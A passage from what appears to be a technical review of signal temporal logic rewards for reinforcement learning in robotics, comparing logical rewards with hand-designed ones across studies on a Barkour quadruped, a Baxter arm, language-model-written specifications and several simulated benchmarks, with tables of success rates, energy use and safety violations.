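| 0.5 | 100% / 1.00 | 100% / 0.90 | 100% / 0.82 | 100% / 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 100% / 1.00 | 100% / 0.96 | 100% / 0.83 | 100% / 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 100% / 1.20 | 100% / 1.08 | 100% / 1.04 | 100% / 1.20 |
| 1.3 | 100% / 1.30 | 100% / 1.27 | 100% / 1.01 | 100% / 1.10 |
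| 1.6 | 100% / 1.40 | 100% / 1.34 | 100% / 0.98 | 100% / 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 100% / 1.40 | 0% / 1.33 | 0% / 1.05 | 100% / 1.10 |
| 2.0 | 5% / 1.40 | 0% / 1.35 | 0% / 1.06 | 100% / 1.10 |
| 2.1 | 0% / 1.40 | 0% / 1.36 | 0% / 1.05 | 100% / 1.10 |

Up to 1.6 m/s, the robot trained with the STL reward only matched the others on speed. It used more energy than the Text2Reward robot at all of these speeds, and more than the robot with the hand-crafted reward at the three lowest, including 75% more at 0.3 m/s. The tiny effort penalty is a likely cause. From 1.3 m/s upwards, the STL robot was more efficient than the one with the hand-crafted reward.

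Above 1.7 m/s the STL policy looks much better, and the robot trained with Text2Reward fell in every run. The STL policy's advantage over the hand-crafted reward is less clear. With the 15% tolerance, a robot passes at a commanded speed of 1.9 m/s if it reaches 1.615 m/s, but at 2.0 m/s it needs 1.70 m/s. A robot that never exceeds about 1.65 m/s would always pass the first test and always fail the second. A top speed just below 1.70 m/s could therefore explain why the hand-crafted reward's pass rate dropped from 100% to 5%, without any sudden loss of control, and the robot never fell.

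That top speed may reflect the training commands. According to the first version, this baseline kept its original velocity ranges, while the STL policy trained with commands up to 1.9 m/s. Zakka and colleagues describe training joystick policies like this one with forward commands up to 1.5 m/s. If the baseline used that range, the test included speeds outside its training range.

The follow-up, however, states that all learned policies were trained with the same command distribution. It also attributes the hand-crafted reward to the original Barkour paper instead of MuJoCo Playground, although the results for that reward are the same as in the first version. If the figures come from the same policy, the two statements about the training commands can't both be right.

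The first version also trained the hand-crafted reward with the velocity ranges and training setup of the STL policy. The resulting policy did much worse. It never succeeded at 0.3 or 0.5 m/s, reached its best success rate of 80% at 1.0 m/s, and fell in about half the runs at 1.9 and 2.0 m/s. Atasever and colleagues conclude that hand-tuned rewards are sensitive to small changes in training. That is plausible, but they used the setup from their own STL policy, and a fair test of sensitivity would also train the STL reward in the baseline's setup.

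A further test in the first version added sideways and turning commands of up to 0.4, twice the training range. The STL policy succeeded in every run up to 1.9 m/s, in 80% at 2.0 and in none at 2.1. The hand-crafted baseline succeeded only between 0.7 and 1.6 m/s, apart from 35% of runs at 0.5, and it now used more energy than the STL policy at every speed.

The clearest improvement was in the gait. The researchers labelled each policy by its dominant pattern of foot contacts. The STL policy showed the intended gait at all nine speeds, the oracle at the six speeds up to 1.6 m/s, and Text2Reward only at the three lowest. According to the first version, the robot trained with the hand-crafted reward kept trotting at high speed.

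This measure favours the STL reward over the hand-crafted one because only the STL reward includes these gaits. A hand-designed reward can include a gait too. *MPC-Injection* (2026), for example, trains a four-legged robot with a reward term that compares each foot with a schedule for a diagonal gait. The term gives full reward if all four feet match, half if three do, and none if only two do. MuJoCo Playground also has environments for tracking a prescribed gait, though not for Barkour. A weighted sum with such a schedule for each speed range would have been the natural baseline, but neither paper includes one.

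Atasever and colleagues also argue that logical rewards make failures easier to diagnose, because the robustness of each requirement shows whether the robot violated it. Recording each term of a weighted sum separately gives some of the same information, but a term such as "squared tilt" has no threshold between acceptable and unacceptable values.

### Specifications written by language models

Writing the formulas still takes an expert, and the follow-up tests whether a language model can do it. Atasever and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Qwen 3.6 from Alibaba the same description of the task and a list of allowed STL operators. The models proposed only the structure, such as "always keep the body above some height", and left the numbers blank. The researchers then did the following:

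1. They recorded 50 expert runs of 500 steps for each gait.
2. They filled in the blanks from the experts' data, using high quantiles for limits on errors and low quantiles for minimum values such as height.
3. They computed the robustness of each formula over the expert runs and discarded it if the median was negative, which means that the experts violated it more than half of the time.
4. They trained a policy with PPO on the remaining formulas.

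The filter replaces a person who would otherwise read the formulas and reject the bad ones. Atasever and colleagues don't report how many formulas the models proposed or how many the filter discarded, so it's unclear how often the formulas were usable. The filter is also lenient, passing a formula that the experts violate 49% of the time. A formula with a free number gets its threshold from the same experts, so it will often pass even if it is pointless. The filter can't detect a missing requirement either.

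People still wrote the prompts, including the three speed ranges and their gaits, trained the experts, and chose the reward's overall form. They also tried five window lengths for each language model and kept the length that performed best in validation. The follow-up doesn't mention a similar search for Text2Reward.

There were two settings. In one, the prompt described the three gaits. In the other, the robot was free to find its own way of moving. The table counts at how many of the nine speeds each policy succeeded in every run:

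| Reward | Speeds tracked | Intended gait | Cost of transport at 0.3 m/s | at 1.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written STL, gaits prescribed | 9 | 9 | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| GPT-written STL, gaits prescribed | 6 | 5 | 1.96 | 1.17 |
| Qwen-written STL, gaits prescribed | 9 | 4 | 1.97 | 1.10 |
| Text2Reward, gaits prescribed | 6 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| GPT-written STL, free gait | 9 | – | 1.16 | 0.95 |
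| Qwen-written STL, free gait | 5 | – | 1.39 | 0.96 |
| Text2Reward, free gait | 9 | – | 0.91 | 0.79 |

No machine-written reward matched the human-written one when the gaits were specified. Qwen's reward followed every speed but produced the wrong gait at the five lowest. GPT's reward produced the right gait at those speeds but became too inaccurate at 1.9 m/s and above. The ranking reversed when no gait was specified. GPT's formulas worked at every speed, while the robot trained on Qwen's fell in every run at 1.6 m/s and above. The two models may have different strengths, but chance could also explain the reversal, because the comparison used one set of formulas from each model and reported no seeds.

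When no gait was prescribed, the policies trained with GPT-written STL and with Text2Reward had perfect scores for speed and survival, and the lowest energy use at most speeds. But in the videos, both robots used a bound-like gait at every speed, and at 0.3 m/s they moved their legs very fast and bounced up and down. Atasever and colleagues call this unnatural and undesirable, and use it to argue for prescribing gaits.

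In their own measurements at 0.3 m/s, however, the bouncing robot trained on GPT's formulas was more energy-efficient, with a cost of transport of 1.16 against 2.10 for the robot with the human-written walking gait. Bouncing could still be bad for a camera, a payload or the motors, but a designer concerned about this could limit vertical movement directly, without specifying the order in which the feet land.

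The experiment with window lengths also raises doubts about the temporal part of the reward. The first column is the number of past steps that the window covers:

| Window (steps) | GPT, free gait | GPT, prescribed | Qwen, free gait | Qwen, prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 56% | 56% | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | 56% | 56% | 61% |
| 20 | 44% | 67% | 56% | 54% |
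| 30 | 67% | 67% | 56% | 28% |

These are success rates averaged over the nine speeds. Longer windows helped in only one of four cases, and only slightly. The best Qwen policy used a window of one past step, which makes its reward close to an ordinary per-step reward. Atasever and colleagues explain that under "always", a stumble keeps lowering the reward after the robot has recovered. With a 30-step window, the penalty lasts more than half a second.

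Neither paper includes tests on a physical robot. The researchers applied domain randomisation to friction and motor strength, and they name the lack of hardware tests as a limitation. Policies trained with hand-designed rewards have already worked on other physical robots. For example, Zakka and colleagues ran a walking policy trained in simulation on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, on grass and concrete.

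### The constants in each reward

The values for the logical reward come from the first version of the paper by Atasever and colleagues, and a single value applies to all three gaits. The last column lists the corresponding constants from Zakka and colleagues' reward terms for their walking robots.

| Quantity | STL reward: walking trot / trot / bound | Constants in the hand-crafted reward |
|---|---|---|
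| Joint torque | at most 18 Nm | weights for torque and energy |
| Roll | at most 10° / 7° / 15° | weights for tilt and tilting speed |
| Pitch | at most 8° / 7° / 15° | same as for roll |
| Body height | at least 0.18 / 0.22 / 0.16 m | weight for vertical speed |
| Forward speed error | at most 0.55 / 0.60 / 0.60 m/s | weight and width of the tracking term |
| Sideways speed error | at most 0.05 m/s | same as for forward speed |
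| Turning speed error | at most 0.05 rad/s | weight and width of its own term |
| Feet on the ground | at least 2 / 2 / none | none |
| Timing error of diagonal legs | at most 0.10 / 0.11 / none | weight, width and height curve for foot phase |
| Diagonal share of two-foot contacts | at least 0.92 / at least 0.99 / at most 0.03 | none |
| Share of time with two feet down | none / at least 0.70 / none | none |
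| Time in which three feet must touch down | 11 steps / none / none | none |
| Share of time in flight | none / none / at least 0.04 | weight, minimum and maximum for time in the air |
| Front feet only; hind feet only | none / none / at least 0.18; 0.16 | none |
| All four feet down | none / none / 0.10 to 0.30 | none |
| Window | 30 / 24 / 24 steps, at least 8 valid | none |
| Soft minimum, β | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.1 | none |
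| Scales for tanh: safety, tracking, gait | 0.9, 0.8, 1.2 / 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 / 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | none |
| Weights: safety, tracking, gait | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 / 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 / 1.0, 1.15, 1.3 | one for each of 16 terms |
| Effort weight | 0.000001 | included above |
| Speeds for changing gait | two pairs, near 0.7 and 1.7 m/s | none |
| Other terms | none | weights for foot slip, foot height, jerky commands, posture, falling and standing still; a target foot height and a default posture |

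Each gait change has two threshold speeds, a higher one for speeding up and a lower one for slowing down, so that the robot doesn't switch back and forth between formulas near the boundary.

The STL reward has about 65 numbers, counting each gait separately, and the hand-crafted one has about 22 plus a default posture and a foot-height curve. The comparison is a little unfair to the STL reward, because it covers three gaits and a person didn't have to guess most of its thresholds. The first version states that fitting to the expert runs also produced the weights and scales. Expert runs can show how far a good robot tilts, but it is harder to see how they would show how much weight to give tilt relative to speed.

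For comparison, the hand-designed reward in *MPC-Injection* has a weight of 4.0 for following the commanded speed, 1.35 for the diagonal gait, 0.75 for time in the air and −0.12 for slipping feet. These weights have no physical meaning on their own, whereas a designer can check a pitch limit of 8 degrees against a video of the robot.

Atasever and colleagues also adjusted the specification by trial. They tested one rule that keeps the body's balance point above the area between the supporting feet and another that limits slipping, but dropped both because they barely helped. For the bounding gait, they removed the requirement to keep two feet on the ground, since a bounding robot has to leave the ground, and raised the top commanded speed from 1.7 to 1.9 m/s.

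## Later logical rewards and what they were tested against

Most researchers who propose a new logical reward test it only against older logical rewards, though Atasever and colleagues also trained a walking robot on a hand-crafted one. Comparing logical rewards with each other can show which works better, but not whether any of them is better than a hand-crafted reward. The TLTL reward and BHNR both did worse than expert rewards in the re-test, so a new logical reward could beat both by a wide margin and still do worse than the simulator's built-in reward.

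Among the five proposals described next, which date from 2017 to 2025, only one came with a hand-designed rival.

### Smoothed robustness for a simulated car

In 2017, Li and colleagues tried to make robustness easier to climb. Their algorithm samples a batch of trajectories, moves each one slightly in the direction that raises its robustness, and then shifts the policy towards the improved trajectories. To find that direction, it replaces each minimum with a smooth approximation, and treats maxima in a similar way:

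min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

The soft minimum of n margins can be lower than the true minimum by up to (log n)/β. The main experiments used β = 9, and the formula for reaching one goal past an obstacle has five margins at each of 200 steps, or about a thousand in one soft minimum. The error can therefore reach 0.77 map units.

The simulated car satisfied this formula after about 30 rounds of 40 episodes. It took about 50 rounds to satisfy a formula for visiting three goals in order. REPS, trained on ordinary robustness, did about as well on the one-goal formula but clearly worse on the three-goal formula.

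### A Baxter arm and three coloured disks

Li, Ma and Belta (2018), in *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, used the Baxter arm again and wrote two hand-designed rewards to compare with the logical one. The arm's hand had to come within 5 cm of a red, a green and a blue disk, in a fixed order in one task and in any order in the other. Each episode lasted at most 100 steps, or 5 seconds.

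The logical reward works in three steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a chart of stages with conditions for moving between them. The ordered task has four stages: no disk reached, red reached, red and green reached, and done.
2. The agent observes the current stage along with the state of the arm and the disks.
3. At every step, the reward is the margin of the condition that would move the arm to another stage. If several conditions would do so, the reward is the largest of their margins.

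The formulas can't contain "always", because the translation to an automaton works only without it. A requirement such as "always stay clear of the table" therefore couldn't be included in the reward. Instead, the episode ended when the hand came too close to the table.

For the ordered task, the hand-designed reward is almost the same as the logical one:

| Disks reached so far | Logical reward (metres) | Hand-designed reward (metres) |
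|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 − distance to red | 0.05 − distance to red |
| Red | 0.05 − distance to green | 0.05 − distance to green |
| Red and green | 0.05 − distance to blue | 0.05 − distance to blue |
| Any other combination | – | −2 |

The results were nevertheless far apart. After training, Li and colleagues ran ten trials per policy from random starting positions. They report the average number of steps to finish, where 100 is the time limit:

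| Reward | Fixed order | Any order |
|---|---|---|
| Logical, with demonstrations | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| Logical, without demonstrations | 35.7 | 34.1 |
| Hand-designed, with demonstrations | 100 | 93.2 |
| Hand-designed, without demonstrations | 99.6 | 95.5 |

Each task had 50 recorded demonstrations in which a person guided the arm by its gripper. The demonstrations made learning with the logical reward faster and steadier but hardly changed the final speed.

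The difference between the agents probably comes from what they could observe. The hand-designed reward tracked which disks the hand had already reached, but the agent trained on it saw only the joint angles and the positions of the disks. When the hand is halfway between red and green, it should go to green if it has already reached red, and to red otherwise. An agent that sees only positions has to do the same thing in both cases. Copying the demonstrations doesn't help, because people moved the arm through such places in both directions.

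The agent with the logical reward also had the advantage of starting each episode at a random stage, so in some episodes it only had to reach the blue disk. Li and colleagues credit the speed-up mainly to the stages and this randomisation. In their first study of the arm, the state for the hand-designed reward included a record of the goals already visited. The 2018 study left this record out, so its hand-designed baseline was weaker in this respect.

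The measure of success was fair to both rewards. The learning curves plot robustness, and a task counts as solved when average robustness settles above zero. With a threshold of 5 cm, no episode can score more than 0.05. An arm that stops 30 cm short of the last disk scores −0.25, which cancels out five perfect episodes, so the average is above zero only if nearly all episodes succeed.

Like the distance reward in the first arm study, the printed rewards can give an arm a higher total for waiting than for finishing the task. Suppose the disks are 40 cm apart and each leg takes 12 steps, about the pace of the trained arms. When the hand reaches red, the reward falls from about zero to −0.35 and climbs back during the next leg. An arm that finishes the two remaining legs loses about 4 points in total. An arm that waits 1 cm outside the red disk loses 0.01 per step, or less than 1 point by the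 end of the episode.

The arms trained on the logical reward didn't wait. Li and colleagues describe the automaton as breaking the task into independent tasks. If the training code also stopped counting future rewards at each change of stage, the incentive to wait would disappear, but the printed equations don't include such a rule.

The hand-designed reward may also discourage the arm from finishing. The combination of all three disks falls under "any other combination", which gives −2 per step. Unless the episode ends as soon as the arm touches blue, an arm that finishes at step 36 loses 128 points over the remaining 64 steps, while an arm that waits just outside blue loses almost nothing. A policy that waited there would also appear in the results as never finishing.

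A fair test would have given both agents the record of disks reached and ended the episode on success for both. The two rewards would then have been nearly identical on the ordered task. Still, the experiment shows that the automaton supplies this record without any work by the designer. Li and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, someone could design a well-shaped reward that speeds up learning on any given task. Their stated aim was to match such a reward without that effort.

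All training took place in simulation. The policies then ran on the physical Baxter without further tuning, and a series of images shows one run of the ordered task. The paper doesn't give a success count for the physical arm or specify whether the ten trials ran on it.

### Deadlines as a narrowing funnel

The disk formulas had no time limits. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward for tasks such as "be within 2 units of this point from step 900 to step 1,300". The reward at step t is

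reward = ρ(state) + γ(t) − ρ_max

Here ρ is the robustness of the part of the formula inside the temporal operator, such as the distance condition, and ρ_max is its highest possible value. The funnel γ(t) starts large and shrinks exponentially. The reward is positive when ρ exceeds ρ_max − γ(t). This lower limit rises over time and reaches zero at the deadline. The agent observes the clock but needs no memory of earlier states.

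For "eventually, between steps a and b", the designer has to choose when the lower limit reaches zero. The limit never drops again before b, so the reward encourages the robot to arrive by the chosen time and then stay, which is more than the formula requires.

The equation also implies that the funnel can't change which policy is best when there is a single requirement at a time and all episodes have the same length. The term γ(t) − ρ_max depends only on time, so it adds the same total to every policy, and the best policy is the one with the highest sum of plain robustness values.

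Saxena and colleagues nevertheless report that a simulated wheeled robot failed to learn its task without the funnel. Since both rewards favour the same behaviour, the difference must come from the learning process or from chance. The plain robustness starts at large negative values, which may be hard for a neural network to fit, and the funnel moves the rewards closer to zero. Saxena and colleagues show one path for each reward and don't mention repeated training runs.

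The funnel does affect the best policy when requirements overlap in time. The reward is then the smallest of the overlapping requirements' values, and the width of each funnel helps determine which value is smallest.

The paper also has a misprint like those in the early papers by Li and colleagues. The pendulum must have both a small angle error and a small angular speed, so its robustness should be 0.05 minus the larger of the two. The printed equation subtracts the smaller, so a pendulum at rest at any angle would get the highest possible value. The plotted angles follow the specification, so the code was probably correct.

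The paper compared the funnel method with an earlier STL method that adds a flag for each requirement to the agent's state. The robot had to stay within 1 unit of a point for 200 steps, and its lowest margin was 0.938 with the funnel and 0.102 with the flags. Both margins are positive, so the robot completed the task with either method. It stayed close to the centre with the funnel. According to the paper, the flag method doesn't consider robustness, so its agent gained nothing by staying near the centre. Training took almost the same time with both methods, about 237 minutes each.

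Saxena and colleagues also trained a simulated Fetch arm, a cart-pole and a cup that catches a ball, but didn't compare their reward with any other on these tasks. They ran one policy on a physical wheeled robot, which had to visit one goal in the first 50 seconds and another between 50 and 90 seconds while avoiding obstacles. They show a successful run with plotted margins and a video, but don't report how many runs they made.

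### Averaging to reduce masking

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, changed the meaning of "and". Instead of the minimum of n margins, their version takes

(sum of the margins − D × erf(0.3 × D)) / n

where D is the gap between the largest and smallest margin, and erf is a smooth function that rises from 0 towards 1. The result is always between the minimum and the average. "Always" works the same way over time steps, and "eventually" adds the D term instead of subtracting it.

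This reduces masking, which they call shadowing. If the first section's robot never gets closer than 0.8 m to the goal, the new "and" gives −0.38 when the robot grazes the obstacle and −0.55 when it goes half a metre in. Ordinary robustness gives the same value in both cases.

In exchange, the score's sign no longer shows whether the robot satisfied the formula. The path from the first section that clips the obstacle now scores +0.02, though the clean path still ranks higher at +0.12. Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need a correct sign, because a robot can learn good behaviour from a specification it never fully satisfies.

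They tested the method on six simulated robots from the gym collection of benchmarks. The specifications ask for a minimum forward speed and, except for the half-cheetah, limits on posture. The rivals were ordinary robustness and three other ways of smoothing or averaging it, all trained with SAC. The table gives the average distance in metres over 100 test runs:

| Robot | Ordinary robustness | Best of the other three | New method |
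|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 307.7 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 12.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Ant (four legs) | 35.0 | 40.0 | 85.0 |
| Walker (two legs) | 8.6 | −0.1 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 26.8 |

The robots trained with the new method met their posture limits in 99 or 100 of 100 runs. They also scored highest on Gym's hand-designed reward in all six cases, which is useful evidence because none of the five methods trained on that reward.

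Singh and Saha used gym's reward only for scoring, though they could easily have trained another agent on it. They took their training settings from Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library, and used its default hopper controller to generate data for an illustration. Their results don't include that controller's distance or safety record.

The comparison among logical rewards also has weak points. The new method's two constants were chosen after trying a range of values on these robots, but the rival methods kept values from earlier papers. The smooth minimum of Li and colleagues was run with β = 1, although they had used 9 in their main results and found that learning was faster with larger values. The reported spread is over test runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

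Two tables in the paper also report different distances for the half-cheetah after a million steps, 541.9 m in one and 416.1 m in the other. The lower figure is below the best rival's 471.3 m. The average margin is 12 in one table and 200 in the other, so the second run probably used a formula about distance instead of speed.

An experiment with the hopper shows how much the threshold matters. The formula required the hopper's forward progress to exceed a threshold within a time limit. The middle column below applies the printed equations to the starting margins from the paper's illustration, so it estimates the reward per step for a hopper that stands still:

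| Threshold | Reward for standing still (estimate) | Distance after training | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.24 | 15.9 | 100 of 100 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 20.7 | 100 of 100 |
| 1 | −0.54 | 0.0 | 0 of 100 |
| 2 | −1.59 | 0.0 | 0 of 100 |

The failed hoppers went nowhere and used almost no motor effort, which doesn't fit Singh and Saha's explanation that a high threshold forces the hopper to jump fast and therefore fall. A more likely cause is that the episode ends when the hopper falls. If the hopper loses half a point or more at every step, falling at once stops the losses. The designer has to find a threshold that avoids this, much as they would have to tune the weight of a survival bonus in a hand-designed reward.

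### Subgoals with times that the algorithm chooses

With the funnel, a person decides when the robot should arrive. In *TGPO* (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization), by Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), the algorithm chooses the time. It splits an STL formula into places to reach or stay in and places to avoid, then assigns a specific time to each place to reach. "Eventually A and eventually B, within 160 steps" might become "A at step 35 and B at step 120".

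During training, the algorithm samples many such schedules, and the policy learns to follow whichever one it receives. A second neural network, the critic, learns to predict how well each schedule will turn out. After training, the robot follows the schedule that the critic rates highest. The method doesn't cover formulas with "or" or "always eventually".

The reward for following a schedule is a weighted sum:

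- 0.5 × the margin to the current subgoal, at every step;
- +20 for completing a subgoal;
- +20 for having completed all of them without entering a forbidden region;
- −3 for every step from the first violation to the end of the episode;
- the robustness of the whole formula at the last step.

People set these weights, including a violation penalty of 1.5 for a four-legged ant and 3.5 for a wheeled robot. A violation with six steps left loses the robot 18 points, less than the 20 it earns for a subgoal. A robot that can reach its last subgoal in time only by crossing a forbidden region therefore gains points by crossing it late in the episode.

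Meng and colleagues tested TGPO in five simulations: a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a seven-joint Franka Panda arm, a quadrotor and the ant. They wrote ten formulas for each robot and trained every method with seven seeds. They compared TGPO with five other methods, none of which used a hand-designed reward. Three used robustness directly, and the other two were earlier STL methods that add history or flags to the agent's state.

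The full version of TGPO succeeded in 87.5% of tests with the moving point, close to the best rival's 84.1%. On harder robots, TGPO reached 86.5% with the quadrotor and 61.6% with the ant, while most rivals were below 10%. The evaluation favoured the rivals, which had ten attempts from each starting position and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO had only one attempt.

The most relevant results for hand-designed rewards come from an ablation with the moving point, in which Meng and colleagues removed parts of the reward:

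| Parts of the reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness at the end only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and violation penalty | 46.9% |
| Robustness, violation penalty and subgoal bonus | 49.8% |
| Robustness, violation penalty and distance to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full reward and state | 89.0% |

Robustness alone was nearly useless as a reward. The biggest gain came from rewarding the robot for getting closer to the next goal, a long-standing idea in hand-designed rewards. The temporal logic formula supplied the list of subgoals and the rules for when each one counts.

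The same ablation supports the explanation for the Baxter result. With robustness, the violation penalty and the distance term, the agent succeeded 84.6% of the time when it could observe the clock and flags for its progress, but only 11.4% of the time when it could observe neither. A good reward is therefore not enough for a task with several stages if the agent can't tell which stage it is in. The Baxter agent with the hand-designed reward couldn't tell which stage it was in either.

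Success fell from 80.3% with random training schedules to 53.8% when the critic chose all of them, a drop that Meng and colleagues attribute to narrow exploration early in training. A mixture of random schedules, schedules the critic scored highly and the best past schedules gave the 89.0% success rate.

### The pattern of rivals

The table adds the automaton-based rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues from 2026, whose comparison with robustness also left out hand-designed rewards.

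| Study | Robots | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated car | Logical | Equal with one goal, better with three in order |
| Li and colleagues, 2018 | Baxter arm, simulated and physical | Hand-designed, for an agent without memory | About 36 steps to finish, against 100 |
| Saxena and colleagues | Wheeled robot, simulated and physical; four simulated benchmarks | Logical | Both robots satisfied the formula, with margins of 0.94 and 0.10 |
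| Singh and Saha | Six simulated walking, running and swimming robots | Logical | Longest distance on all six |
| Meng and colleagues | Five simulated systems, including an arm, a quadrotor and an ant | Logical | Highest overall success rate |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | Cart-pole and four simulated arm and hand tasks | Logical | Better than robustness in four of five |

These results suggest that agents learn better from rewards that track progress through a formula than from the robustness of the whole formula, and that averaging margins can work better than taking their minimum. They don't show whether logical rewards are better or worse than hand-designed ones, because the only hand-designed reward tested was used to train an agent that lacked the information it needed.

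Some of these studies lack a comparison with a hand-designed reward because their tasks, such as "be here from step 900 to step 1,300, then there", don't come with one. The researchers would have had to write and tune it themselves, and readers could doubt that they had tried hard enough. But each of the six gym robots comes with a reward that many people have used, so the comparison would have needed only one extra column showing the distance and safety of agents trained on that reward.

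## Across the studies: learning speed, violations, unintended behaviour and remaining manual tuning

Seven of the studies described so far trained agents on both a logical reward and a hand-designed one. The table has a dash where no entry can be given.

| Study | Robot | Origin of the rival reward | Tuning of the rival | Yardstick | Seeds | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Simulated planar arm; Baxter arm with toast | Invented for the paper | Grid search; by hand on the Baxter | Robustness; ten placements of toast | 4 in simulation | Tie with one goal; logical with three goals and with toast |
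| Li and colleagues, 2018 | Baxter arm with disks | Invented for the paper | No weights to tune | Steps to finish | – | Logical |
| Balakrishnan and Deshmukh | Cart-pole; quadrotor | Benchmark's usual reward; a published reward | None | Steps before the pole falls; each reward's own return | Several | Logical on cart-pole; unclear on the quadrotor |
| Berducci and colleagues | Two driving tasks and six others | Shipped with the environments | Learning settings tuned with it | Safe completion of the task | 10 | Expert over TLTL and BHNR on all eight; expert and HPRS four each |
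| Wang and colleagues | Three cars in CARLA | Based on earlier driving studies | – | Return under the STL reward; safety rate | – | Logical, with a safety shield |
| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues | Agent on a grid with a key and a door | The environment's original reward | No weights to tune | Whether the agent learned the task | 5 per grid size | Logical |
| Atasever and colleagues | Barkour quadruped | A published reward | None in the main test | Speed within 15% of the command; gait | Not stated | Tie on speed up to 1.9 m/s, logical above; logical on gait |

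The table omits two studies that nearly qualify. Kapoor and colleagues scored their formula-guided controllers with standard rewards but didn't use such rewards to train or guide any controller. Bogdoll and colleagues compared two versions of the same reward.

In all seven studies, the researchers who ran the rival rewards had also proposed one of the logical rewards. Hand-designed rewards clearly won only in the study by Berducci and colleagues, which used widely available rivals and more random seeds than the other studies are known to have used.

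### Rival strength and the size of the advantage

The temporal logic rewards outperformed the weakest hand-designed rewards by the widest margins, such as the toast reward with hand-tuned weights and the disk reward for an arm without memory. They only matched the grid-searched distance reward on the one-goal task and the published Barkour reward at most speeds.

The eight tasks of Berducci and colleagues allow a more careful check, because the logical reward, HPRS, is built the same way in each. The figures below are averages of the shares of episodes that ended safely at the target:

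| Tasks | Expert reward | HPRS | Advantage of HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four where the expert reward stayed below 80% | 63% | 84% | +21 points |
| Four where it reached 96% or more | 98% | 90% | −8 points |

Part of this pattern arises because HPRS can't be more than one point ahead when its rival succeeds in 99% of episodes. But HPRS did about equally well in both groups, so most of the change in its advantage comes from how well the expert reward did. The advantage also depends heavily on one task, the hardcore walker. Over the other seven tasks, the expert reward is ahead by an average of less than one point.

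HPRS is still useful to a designer who can't tell in advance whether a hand-designed reward is good, because its worst completion rate was 73%, compared with 29% for the expert rewards.

Across the studies, the effect of task type is hard to separate from the strength of the hand-designed reward. Researchers wrote their own comparison rewards when no standard one existed, mostly for tasks with an order or a change of behaviour partway through. Temporal logic should also suit these tasks best, so its advantage there could come from the task or from a weak comparison reward. The planar arm results fit both explanations. The logical reward matched the hand-designed reward on one goal and did better on three goals in order, but the distance reward for three goals also had a flaw that penalised reaching a goal.

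Telling the explanations apart would take a strong rival on an ordered task, and none of the seven studies trained one.

### Learning speed

Four of the seven studies plotted learning curves for both kinds of reward: the two on the Baxter arm, the one on the cart-pole and quadrotor, and the HPRS study. Policies trained with the logical reward learned faster in most of these plots. The exceptions were the planar arm's one-goal task and the re-tests of TLTL and BHNR. The Barkour study compared finished policies after a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't show which reward led to faster learning.

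The learning curves are hard to compare because of what they measure. Both Baxter studies plotted robustness, and the quadrotor study plotted each agent's own reward. Only the cart-pole curve, which shows the number of steps before the pole falls, clearly avoids this problem.

In their preprint, Berducci and colleagues tested each policy on ten episodes after every 10,000 training steps and plotted their combined score for safety, target and comfort. They warn against using this score to judge whether the learning algorithm has converged, since no agent trained on it, but they use the same plots to report that HPRS converges faster to policies that do the task. The two statements are compatible because the score can show when a policy starts to succeed, even if it can't show when the reward the policy was trained on stops improving. But the score uses the same priorities as HPRS, so it will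 tend to rise earlier for HPRS.

They also limit the result to the training budget they used, saying that HPRS gives a better learning signal within it. With a fixed budget, a reward that teaches slowly looks the same as one that doesn't work. With more than three million steps, the expert reward on the hardcore walker might have done much better than 29%, or it might have stayed there.

HPRS relies on potential-based shaping, and *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that the studies reporting faster learning from such shaping mostly used grid worlds or systems with few dimensions. The HPRS results partly fit this pattern. HPRS fell furthest short of an expert reward on the humanoid, which has 17 joints, but it did well on the small racing cars, which had 64 laser readings as input.

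### Constraint violations

Three of the seven studies counted safety violations. Berducci and colleagues did so on all eight tasks, Wang and colleagues did so for the cars in the traffic jam, and Atasever and colleagues counted falls. The cars with the STL reward also had a safety shield, so their safety rate can't be credited to the reward. In the main Barkour test, neither the hand-crafted reward nor the human-written STL reward led to falls.

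That leaves the eight tasks. Averaged over them, the share of episodes that broke a safety requirement was:

| Reward | All eight tasks | Without solo driving |
|---|---|---|
| HPRS | 6% | 7% |
| Expert | 8% | 6% |
| TLTL | 19% | 13% |
| BHNR | 75% | 71% |

HPRS was slightly safer overall than the expert reward only because the solo racing car trained with the expert reward crashed in 26% of episodes. Outside solo driving, TLTL's low figure mostly reflects robots that stayed safe without reaching the target.

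These counts are for trained policies, so they leave out the damage a robot does while learning on hardware. Li and colleagues avoided that damage by removing the toaster during training.

A logical reward also doesn't turn a requirement into a hard constraint. The method in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, from September 2026, first computes a "tube" from the specification, a region of allowed states that changes over time, and then uses the reward to guide the system towards the middle of it. In the cart-pole experiment, the system can leave the tube briefly, and the policy steers it back because the reward keeps rising in that direction. The paper presents this recovery as an advantage over analytical controllers, which need a feasibility condition to hold, and leaves hard guarantees against violations to future work. A well-designed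 penalty would also steer the system back without guaranteeing that it never violates the requirement.

### Unintended behaviour

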